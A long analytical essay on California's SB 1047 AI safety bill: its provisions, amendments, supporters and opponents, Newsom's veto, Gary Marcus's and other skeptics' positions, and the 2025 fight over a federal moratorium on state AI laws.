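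A capability skeptic could accept that somebody would soon build such models and still doubt that they would be dangerous. The committee was also unsure, saying that models of this size might turn out to be completely harmless and that a much smaller one might someday be capable of catastrophe. It therefore allowed the state to revise the number of operations starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation or a new law. If training costs fell quickly, a dangerous model might have cost less than that minimum.

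Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, raised a related problem. The committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). By comparison, leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Yet under the final text, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became legally responsible as its developer only after using at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Someone might make a safe model dangerous with far less computing and money, so companies that release open models worried about being held responsible for other people's changes.

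The bill centered on the safety protocol. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to describe in it how they would test a model, what would make them shut it down, and how they had accounted for people modifying it after release. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a catastrophe, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Someone who thought the companies' claims were exaggerated could support the protocol as a way to make them show their evidence.

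The shutdown requirement owed more to the fear of losing control over AI than any other rule did. The February text defined a shutdown as stopping every copy "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a switch into software that strangers had downloaded. The committee limited the duty to copies the developer controlled and said that the switch could be in the hardware. This made the rule more workable but less useful in the situations that catastrophic-risk advocates fear most, since a developer could not shut down a model that a thief had copied or that had somehow escaped. The rule would still have been useful for stopping a faulty model on the company's own computers, which people could want without believing in superintelligence.

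Under the June version of the bill, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This requirement was fairly close to a licensing regime, even if private auditors issued the certificates, though the committee insisted that the bill did not create one. The final text dropped the certificate and brought the audits forward to 2026. Auditors would report on whether a company had complied, and the company would publish the report with redactions.

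The bill's whistleblower protection grew broader. In February, it covered employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the bill's rules. By August, employees could also report to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even one too small to count as a covered model. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who had complained. Of the bill's rules, this one probably depended least on anyone's view of AI, because employees can expose a company that exaggerates its product's safety as well as one that hides a dangerous ability.

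The $500 million figure applied to only some of the harms that the final text defined as "critical harm". Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counted whatever the financial cost. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A final clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity to public safety and security. Discrimination, ordinary misinformation and most of the everyday failures that Marcus associated with "mediocre AI" would not have counted.

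Legislators also had to decide how much a model must contribute to a harm for the bill to cover it. In February, the bill covered only harms that would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could as easily have used a knife. The final version instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

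None of these rules applied only to systems as intelligent as a person. The bill's opening findings mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, and said that future AI might create new threats if not properly controlled. The Assembly committee's analysis was much less neutral. It quoted at length from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, reprinted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and presented the bill as a response to a loss of control that might end humanity. A critic who had refused to sign the pause letter because of its language would therefore have found the same language in the committee's case for SB 1047, but not in the bill itself.

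### A $150 million model and $600 million of damage

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and releases it in 2026. Criminals get the model to write precise instructions for attacking an electricity grid. The attack causes $600 million of damage but kills nobody.

Under the February text, the company first had to decide whether it could make the positive safety determination. If it did so because it expected the model to score lower on the relevant tests than an earlier model that had already qualified, it would have certified this under penalty of perjury and begun training without a safety protocol or a shutdown capability. After the attack, a court would have asked whether the determination was reasonable. The determination would have been unreasonable if the company had ignored a danger that another developer or the federal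 government's AI Safety Institute had identified by the time of release, and the company would then have violated every duty it thought it was exempt from.

The attorney general would then have had to sue. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. That comes to $15 million if computing was the only such cost, or $18 million if the company had also spent $30 million on data. For a later violation, the maximum was 30 percent, or $45 million if computing was the only such cost. The court could also have awarded damages to the people harmed, conceivably for the entire $600 million, and ordered the company to delete the model.

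Under the final text, the company could not exempt itself by certification. It had to write and publish a safety protocol before training, and test the model and put safeguards in place before release. Within 30 days of release, it had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to hire an auditor every year and report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it. The attack would have counted as a critical harm unless the criminals could reasonably have found the same instructions elsewhere.

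The company would not have owed money simply because criminals had used its model. Neither version imposed strict liability, so the attorney general would have had to show that the company had broken a rule, such as by failing to take reasonable care over its safeguards. A court would have considered the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how carefully the company had investigated the risks. A company that did well on all of these might have owed nothing under SB 1047. One that had skipped its tests could have been fined up to $15 million for a first violation or $45 million for a later one. It could also have owed damages, possibly including punitive damages, and the state's legal fees. A $15 million fine is only 2.5 percent of the loss, so the damages would have mattered far more.

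Small changes to the example alter the result considerably:

- If computing cost only $90 million and salaries made up the rest of the $150 million, the model would have fallen outside the final bill altogether. The February text would still have covered it.
- If criminals had used the model to cheat shoppers out of $600 million, they would not have attacked critical infrastructure, and they, not the model, would have been in charge. The attorney general would have had to argue that the fraud was a comparable grave harm to public safety.
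- If the attack on the grid had caused $400 million of damage, the company might still have paid a fine. The $500 million figure determined which dangers a developer had to guard against, but the state could seek a fine for any violation that harmed people or property.
- If nobody had attacked anything and the company had merely failed to write a protocol, the state could have sought a fine under the February text. Under the final text, it could not do so without an imminent threat to public safety.

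The last change gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for, but the final text still allowed the attorney general to ask a court to order a company to comply before anyone was hurt. The February text had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, a condition absent from the final text. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, accurately described SB 1047 as imposing a form of liability on developers, but omitted that they would also have had duties to test, publish and report from the start.

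### Supporters and opponents

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, backed SB 1047 from the beginning. So did two former defense officials, for reasons that don't depend on AI escaping human control. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, thought the bill addressed the most dangerous near-term risks in a feasible way. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, was concerned that a hostile country might steal a powerful model.

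Later supporters had even less to do with AI research. The Verge listed the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A group of celebrities, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, also wrote to Newsom. They thanked him for recently signing two bills that restricted digital replicas of performers, then asked him to sign SB 1047, which they said was about "protecting everyone". The bill's main rules would not have protected an actor's likeness or a service worker's job. These unions had no obvious professional stake in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so general distrust of technology companies may explain their support better than any forecast about AI.

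In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies strengthened the case for whistleblower protection with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that their companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Assembly committee began its analysis of SB 1047 with this letter. The employees listed inequality and misinformation as risks alongside human extinction, so a reader could accept their complaint about corporate secrecy without sharing all their fears.

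Most of the AI industry opposed the bill, including OpenAI and Meta. So did trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Meta's California policy manager told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm innovation, especially in open-source AI. Meta had a lot at stake, since people had downloaded its Llama 3 models 20 million times in about four months.

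The chamber of commerce argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use. The argument has some merit, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email shows, but it applies poorly to the bill's final text, which required developers to take only reasonable care. On responsibility for misuse, AI ethics critics such as the DAIR authors were closer to the bill's supporters than to the chamber.

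Wiener could less easily dismiss opposition from politicians as self-interest. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on the day of the August amendments and urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. Other critics complained that it dealt with far-off apocalyptic scenarios instead of privacy and misinformation. That was true of SB 1047 alone, but some of the other AI bills before the Legislature that year, about 50 in all, addressed those problems.

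### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought California might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. His main objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous or more so.

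This was a good criticism of the $100 million minimum. The Assembly committee had already acknowledged that training costs might fall until cheaper models could cause catastrophes, and that legislators might then have to change the law. But the criticism is an odd reason to have no rule for large models in the meantime, since a state can inspect large chemical plants before it decides how to handle small ones.

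Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In his view, the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His focus on how systems are used is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for regulating particular uses of AI, and a rule based on deployment would also have been nearer to what Marcus had asked for in the Senate. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a developer would have assessed its model for catastrophic risks without having to reassess it each time somebody used it to summarize an email. And since one general-purpose model can both summarize emails and help plan a cyberattack, a rule based only on the model's intended uses might not cover the attack.

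Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, and to his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure. He and the bill's supporters disagreed about timing. Newsom wanted more evidence before the state set the rules, while SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by making companies test their models and report incidents. The bill's approach had a clear attraction for capability skeptics, because mandatory tests might have exposed any exaggeration in the companies' claims.

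In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while there was still time to change the text. Newsom's two criticisms can be consistent, since a law based on uses could cover more models while demanding less of the harmless ones. But legislators would have had to write an almost entirely different bill to satisfy Newsom, and he gave them no draft.

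The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom, saying that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and risked the state's position as a global hub.

### Which allies supporters wanted next

The sponsors blamed the defeat mainly on the technology industry's influence. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle presented SB 1047 as a popular bill that had lost to wealthy companies. Wiener's office likewise claimed that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support from voters in both parties, though its statement on the veto gave no figures. On this account, supporters already had the public on their side and needed organized groups that could make a governor pay attention.

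Supporters of SB 1047 thought they had found allies. Wiener particularly credited "Hollywood", women's groups and youth activists, and expected their coalition to continue. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the bill had energized young leaders across the country, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spoke of a national movement. The bill's three sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation.

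They would also need to persuade experts whom Newsom trusted. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom announced that his administration had recruited leaders in the field to help the state. Wiener said he looked forward to working with them in the next legislative session, and the following year he sponsored a narrower transparency law, SB 53. Another route was to pass laws in other states. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that legislators elsewhere would copy the bill or try something similar.

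The sponsors overlooked some of the bill's opponents when they talked about industry money. Wald had said that the August amendments ignored the concerns of universities and open-source developers, and the members of Congress who asked for a veto were Democrats whose support Wiener might have hoped for. More support from actors or more warnings from Hinton would not necessarily have won these groups over, but they might have listened to scientists who doubted the industry's claims and still wanted the rules. Wiener's statement on the veto cited Hinton and Bengio as the bill's scientific supporters and did not mention Marcus.

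## Why Gary Marcus backed SB 1047 and other skeptics did not

In August 2024, Marcus published an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had just attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*. After the bill was amended on August 15, he wrote an essay titled *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He still supported the bill but was much less happy with it.

Marcus wrote mostly about how companies behave and what laws can do about it, and neither text depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become. This helps explain why he agreed with Hinton about the bill while other skeptics of language models opposed it.

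### Marcus's case for the bill

Li had argued that SB 1047 would "unduly punish developers" because nobody, least of all a "budding" coder, can predict every possible use of a model. Marcus answered that the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions against a short list of severe harms, not to predict every use, and that companies had already promised to do much of this in talks at the White House and in Seoul. He added that most of the requirements applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and that a company with that much to spend was not small.

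Marcus relied most heavily on the lack of alternatives. Li said she favored governing AI, but she had not explained how she would deal with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or serious crimes committed by an autonomous model. Marcus favored SB 1047 "with no other serious proposal on offer", and he invited her to suggest something better. His argument required only that the bill be better than no law, but Li believed roughly that it would do more damage than having none.

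Marcus also told Li that makers of drugs, cars and aircraft have to evaluate their products against set standards. He quoted a remark by Hinton, Bengio and two colleagues that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an industry lobbyist answers this kind of comparison by saying that airlines have established best practices, while AI is still changing fast. Representative Zoe Lofgren similarly wrote, in a letter that CalChamber (2024) quotes, that the science of AI safety is in its infancy.

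AI does differ from sandwiches in this way, but SB 1047 partly allowed for the difference. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains, developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans. Lofgren also complained that companies would have to follow guidance that did not exist yet, but the version that passed only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

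In the August essay, Marcus put more weight on deterrence. He would count the bill a success if the threat of a lawsuit made even one company think harder about what it was doing, even if no court ever penalized anybody under it. He didn't want another company to do nothing when it should have known better, as he thought Ford had with the Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for catching fire in rear-end collisions. He also called the bill's whistleblower protections critical, citing what former OpenAI employees had said.

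Marcus got part of the deterrence argument from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Ramakrishnan told him that AI developers, like everyone else, already had a duty to take reasonable care, but that the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. If he was right, predictions that the bill would ruin California's AI industry were far-fetched, because it would have imposed much the same duty developers already had. But the liability rules would then have added less protection than many supporters hoped. Most of the bill's new requirements would have been for planning, publishing, auditing and reporting.

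Marcus thought the most important reason to support SB 1047 was that its defeat would discourage later bills. People would conclude that "Big Tech always wins", and nobody would bother to try again. If the bill passed, everyone would see that innovation continued and that no major company had left California, and regulating AI would start to seem ordinary.

The veto left the second prediction untested, and the first was too gloomy. California legislators introduced another AI safety bill the following year, and a working group that Newsom commissioned after the veto mostly recommended the same policies he had just rejected, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. But the group said little about legal liability, and Transformer describes the new bill as much weaker than SB 1047.

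### Would the law have worked only after a disaster?

Marcus wrote that the August amendments "broke my heart". He particularly disliked the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He feared that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars would "make mincemeat of" the new wording. Cases could take many years. He recalled a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about letting the lawyers "clean up the mess" afterwards.

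His other complaint was that the bill was too narrow. He thought Lofgren's letter was "somewhat problematic", but he agreed with her that SB 1047 did too little about misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, the environment and jobs. He worried that if it passed, legislators might decide they had taken care of AI. He wanted a comprehensive federal law, and warned that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" really could stifle AI development. In the same essay, he still urged the governor to sign the state bill, and saw no contradiction in taking what was available.

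Marcus also said the amended bill could "basically" be used only "after something really bad happens". Brookings read the amendments similarly, saying the attorney general could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

The version the California Legislature passed doesn't support this claim, because the attorney general could still seek a court order against a developer before anyone was hurt. Only fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, and the harm did not have to be catastrophic.

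The bill would also have helped the state learn of trouble early. Developers would have had to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm followed. These included the theft of a model, a failure of the controls around it, and a model acting without a user's request. Companies that rented out huge amounts of computing power would have had to find out who their customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model. The state could have fined such a company up to $50,000 for a first violation, even if no harm had occurred.

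Marcus was closer to the truth about money. A developer that skipped its safety tests and got lucky might have had to obey a court order and pay the state's legal costs, but it would not have paid a fine. This seriously weakened deterrence, which he expected to be the law's main benefit. A company tempted to skip the tests would have known that if it was caught early, the worst likely result was an order to run them.

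It is less clear whether "reasonable care" was as weak a standard as Marcus feared. Comparison with other developers' safety plans would have helped a careless company in a careless industry, but the bill did not make that comparison conclusive. The bill also had two provisions, which Marcus did not mention, that limited how lawyers could help a company avoid liability. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability onto customers, and courts could look past a corporate structure set up to avoid liability.

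### LeCun and the "distorted view"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is often called one of the three godfathers of AI, along with Hinton and Bengio. Like Marcus, he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun responded the next day that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could do in the near term. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

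If LeCun was right, the law would have improved safety very little, because the models it covered would not have been capable of causing a catastrophe. He also said, in a July post reproduced by Fortune (2024), that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

The first half of this has two problems. LeCun's explanation fits employees who think their own laboratory is close to something enormous, but it doesn't fit Marcus, whose opinion of language models was at least as low as LeCun's. Also, the employees' letter was about easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model far short of human-level intelligence could help with either, so a long timeline for human-level intelligence isn't much reassurance. Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors likewise told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes than on extinction.

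SB 1047 would have burdened developers even if LeCun was right and tests on their models found nothing harmful. They would have had to pay for plans, audits and legal advice, and uncertainty about what a jury might think could have put them off releasing a model at all. These costs are probably small next to a $100 million training run for a company that sells access to its own model, but the legal uncertainty matters more for one that gives its model away.

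LeCun's point about open models was stronger than his forecast, and Marcus never properly answered it. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", LeCun wrote, as Lovely quotes him. Small companies and universities often build on models that large companies release for free. If the law scared Meta into withholding its models, these small companies and universities would suffer even though none of them came near the $100 million threshold. Marcus's reply to Li, that the threshold spared little companies, addresses only whom the law would regulate directly.

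Supporters had some better replies. The bill allowed open release but forbade releasing any covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Brookings notes that existing negligence law may already expose developers to similar liability. Accountable AI's newsletter series *SB 1047* concedes that earlier wording left some doubt about how to comply, but finds the feared effects on start-ups and open models unconvincing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, told Lovely that the predicted stifling of progress would "fail to materialize".

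Brookings reports that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury that heard this might well decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless, whatever safeguards it came with. Supporters of the bill would agree with that verdict. LeCun didn't expect dangerous models any time soon, so he thought the bill would mostly scare people away from releasing harmless ones.

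### The objection that the law would certify the hype

Some opponents went further and said the bill was about things that did not exist. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary, they charged that it rested on alarmist fantasies. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, said in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill, and that he would have preferred a narrower one about specific near-term harms. In a longer version of the remark, printed in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, he also supports thoughtful consideration of safety.

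Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made the most plainly skeptical argument. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he says that most people who worry publicly about rogue AI mistake AI's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. He accepts that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, are dangerous, but thinks applying the bill's safeguards to an AI that writes poetry would be overkill. He is "not sure the benefits are worth the costs", a milder objection than most opponents raised.

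The poetry example is not very good. Lemley describes the bill as covering "all AI projects", but it covered only models above the computing and cost thresholds. A $100 million model would write computer code and much else besides poetry, and a safety tester would worry about the code.

A reader who commented under Marcus's August essay made the sharpest version of the objection. The reader called language models "fluent, but not competent" and argued that by treating them as potential weapons, California would provide "government certification to the hype" and so help the industry that was protesting against the bill. The reader also expected outside auditors to collect large fees for checking models that posed no danger, and asked whether computers had "materially" enabled the Manhattan Project.

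The comment doesn't identify its author, so it can be judged only on its reasoning, which is close to the complaint about criti-hype that some AI ethics critics had already made against the pause letter. If the danger is imaginary, even a strict law spreads the companies' message that their product is immensely powerful, because officials appear to confirm it.

Another reader commenting on the same essay answered that SB 1047 was "a simple transparency and liability bill", which is roughly right. The bill required developers to find out whether a model could cause a critical harm, but did not assume that it could. Each year, a developer had to send the attorney general a statement describing the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, how large they were, and how it had checked. A company that privately thought its model was weak would have had trouble advertising it as world-changing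 while filing a statement that it could do very little.

The industry's opposition also counts against the idea that the bill was a gift to AI companies, though not decisively, since companies can dislike a law's costs and still enjoy the publicity. Part of the objection still holds. A threshold based on computing power suggests that danger grows with scale, which is much the same as what AI companies tell investors. Developers would also have run most of the tests themselves, and one that wanted to look formidable could have written a frightening assessment. Skeptics therefore had good reason to ask for independent testing, but less reason to prefer no testing.

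### Li and Ng

Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng often appear on lists of scientists who opposed SB 1047, but neither is simply a capability skeptic. Ng thinks AI will benefit billions of people. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he argued that lawmakers should regulate applications and leave general-purpose technology alone. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to build a bomb. He praised two examples of regulation aimed at harmful uses: a bill on pornographic deepfakes that had passed the US Senate that July, and federal action against fake product reviews.

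Ng called AI's dangers "hypothetical" and blamed "irresponsible fear-mongering" for the bill, but someone who expects superintelligence next year could still accept the motor argument. The usual reply to that argument is that SB 1047 didn't require guarantees. By the time Ng's essay appeared on August 29, the bill required reasonable care, and a California Assembly committee had already said its requirements were "not onerous". Developers can also train a model to refuse some requests, however imperfectly, while a manufacturer can't do the same with a motor. Ng could fairly answer that people can undo this training once a model is open.

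Li's main objections were that the bill would burden small developers and that its "kill switch" requirement would "devastate the open-source community". Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

Brookings judges Li less harshly on this point than Marcus did. An amendment in June limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, but the same text still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed this only in the final amendments, after her article appeared. Brookings agrees with Marcus that she misdescribed how the bill treated small developers. Bengio also answered her in *Fortune* with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), which called the bill a light-touch first step.

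### Critics who took no clear side

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not appear to have publicly supported or opposed SB 1047. Their remark in "AI as Normal Technology" about the camp that formed during the debate does not show which side they favored. But opponents of the bill used their ideas. When Ng attacked it, he credited them with the point that safety is a property of applications, not models.

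They might have supported some parts of SB 1047 and opposed others. The bill had the transparency requirements and audits that they favor, but they would probably have disliked making a developer responsible for judging, before release, whether a model was too dangerous for anyone to have. This is an inference from what they have written about other proposals, and it isn't enough to count them as opponents.

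The AI ethics critics are also hard to classify as supporters or opponents of the bill. Alex Hanna, head of research at DAIR, told KQED that the attention to SB 1047 showed that California's lawmakers were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She said the bill had got the most noise "for God knows what reason". She would rather have seen lawmakers consider standards for the technology that government contractors use and a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. In those comments, she criticized lawmakers' priorities but did not say that Newsom should veto the bill.

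Hanna works at the institute that Timnit Gebru founded, but her remarks can't be taken as Gebru's, and a statement on SB 1047 by Gebru herself is hard to find. Statements on the bill are also hard to find from the AI Now Institute and from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has long criticized exaggerated claims about machine intelligence. They may have disliked the bill, had no strong opinion, or been busy with something else, and their earlier criticism of AI companies doesn't show which.

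### Business ties

Supporters of the bill often attributed scientists' opposition to their employers and investors. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed SB 1047 and had built its strategy around releasing models openly. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the most coordinated campaign against the bill, had recently backed Li's billion-dollar start-up, and that *Fortune* had not told its readers. Marcus told Li in his open letter that he was certain of her good faith. In the later essay, he complained that the bill's opponents included "at least one prominent academic" in whom the firm had invested heavily, presumably Li.

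These ties probably explain LeCun's defense of open models better than his view that language models were a dead end. The defense matched Meta's interests, but the dead-end view did not, since Meta was spending heavily on language models. Meta's position also did not determine the views of all its staff, since some employees signed the September letter supporting the bill.

Li's case is harder to judge. She later served on the working group that said so little about liability. That omission fits both her stated concern about punishing developers and what an investor in AI companies would want. Either way, *Fortune* should have disclosed the investment. TIME listed Ng's roles at the end of his essay, including managing general partner of AI Fund, so readers could make up their own minds.

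The supporters had interests too. Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. After the August amendments gave it much of what it wanted, it decided that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. Jack Clark, its policy chief, had said the previous year that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". Elon Musk's AI company would have faced the same duties as its competitors, so his support could have cost him money, hurt his rivals, or both. Nonprofits that campaign against catastrophic AI risk need donors and officials to believe the risk is real. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, part of the story behind SB 1047 was that someone asked a friend of the blogger to explain AI risk to a state senator.

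Marcus was promoting a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, which was due out on September 17. He ended his August essay by telling readers that its release "could not be more timely". In it he argues that technology companies praise regulation in public and fight it in private. The defeat of SB 1047 would have illustrated this at least as well as its passage, so the book gave him a reason to write about the bill but little reason to want it to pass.

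Some of the employees who signed the September letter have a better claim to have spoken against their interests, since their employers opposed the bill and many signers presumably owned shares. LeCun's remark about inflated estimates of "their employer's lead" suggests a different motive, the pleasure of believing that one's work is momentous. Neither explanation fits Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, as easily. He backed the bill although OpenAI officially opposed it, and wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the company had never offered him equity.

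Nearly everyone prominent in the argument had something to gain, if only attention, so motives do little to settle it. They are most useful for deciding which claims to check. Li's claims about small developers and Anthropic's about enforcement were both worth checking, and Li's did not hold up very well.

### What the skeptics disagreed about

The skeptics differed most clearly over open models. LeCun, Li and Ng all treated open release as nearly essential for research and competition, while Marcus barely discussed it except in connection with the kill switch. If legislators had exempted open models altogether, LeCun and Li would have lost their best arguments, but Lemley and the reader who complained about hype would have kept nearly all of their objections.

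Distrust of big companies also mattered, but Marcus and Ng shared it. Marcus mainly feared that companies would release dangerous products. He remembered Altman telling senators that he strongly favored regulation while OpenAI tried behind the scenes to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and he concluded that voluntary promises could not be relied on. Ng feared that companies would write the rules, and he accused some makers of proprietary models of lobbying for regulations that would cripple their free competitors. His fear looks exaggerated for SB 1047, since OpenAI and Google both opposed it, but it is reasonable in general.

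Marcus and Hanna agreed about much of what SB 1047 left out, but they disagreed about how passing it would affect other AI laws. Marcus expected it to make the next law easier to pass, though he worried that legislators would think the job was done. Hanna thought the bill was already drawing attention away from discrimination, and KQED reports that legislators stripped down a bill on that subject. But Newsom had just signed a batch of narrower AI bills when he vetoed SB 1047, so the fight over it did not block all other AI legislation. People who thought the bill gave official backing to hype had another reason to dislike the precedent, because they believed later laws would be based on a false picture of the technology.

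The remaining disagreement was about how dangerous unreliable systems are. Lemley reasoned that a machine that only sounds intelligent is less dangerous than people fear, while Marcus had long argued that it is dangerous because people will trust it with things it can't do. This is probably Marcus's most distinctive belief as a skeptic, but it gave him only a modest reason to support SB 1047, which ignored most of the harm that mediocre AI does. The belief was a better argument for the review and recall powers he had requested in the Senate. He supported the California bill mainly because he distrusted the companies and wanted a legislature to begin somewhere, and he told his readers that the bill was "just a start".

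## The fight over state AI laws and the search for agreed measures, 2025 to early 2026

Marcus had warned in 2024 that a patchwork of state laws could stifle AI development. In May 2025, House Republicans added to a federal budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marcus opposed it almost at once because he had wanted a national law that would make state laws unnecessary, and the provision did not create one.

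Federal preemption overrides or forbids state laws on a subject, usually putting a federal rule in their place. This moratorium included no such replacement, which the Carnegie Endowment identified as the source of much of the confusion in the debate. Its analysis concluded that overriding all state AI laws was probably unnecessary for now, though Congress might start with national security or transparency.

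### The ten-year moratorium

On May 14, Marcus and eight Democratic state legislators published an open letter, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues' *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*. Five days later, he and one of the legislators, Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, adapted it for the legal site Lawfare as *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025). They defended laws that had little to do with catastrophe, such as twenty states' regulations on deepfakes in election campaigns and Colorado's law on AI used in important decisions about consumers and employees. They mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly, for example when they noted that the moratorium would also block laws like the one California had tried to pass.

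They exaggerated somewhat when they wrote that states could not regulate AI "in any way" and would lose all their privacy legislation. The Carnegie Endowment more cautiously described a bar on enforcing most state AI laws. The exaggeration did not affect their main point, which was that Congress had done almost nothing about AI and was about to stop the only legislatures that had acted.

The opposition grew to include legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on laws protecting children and privacy. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night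 of voting. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

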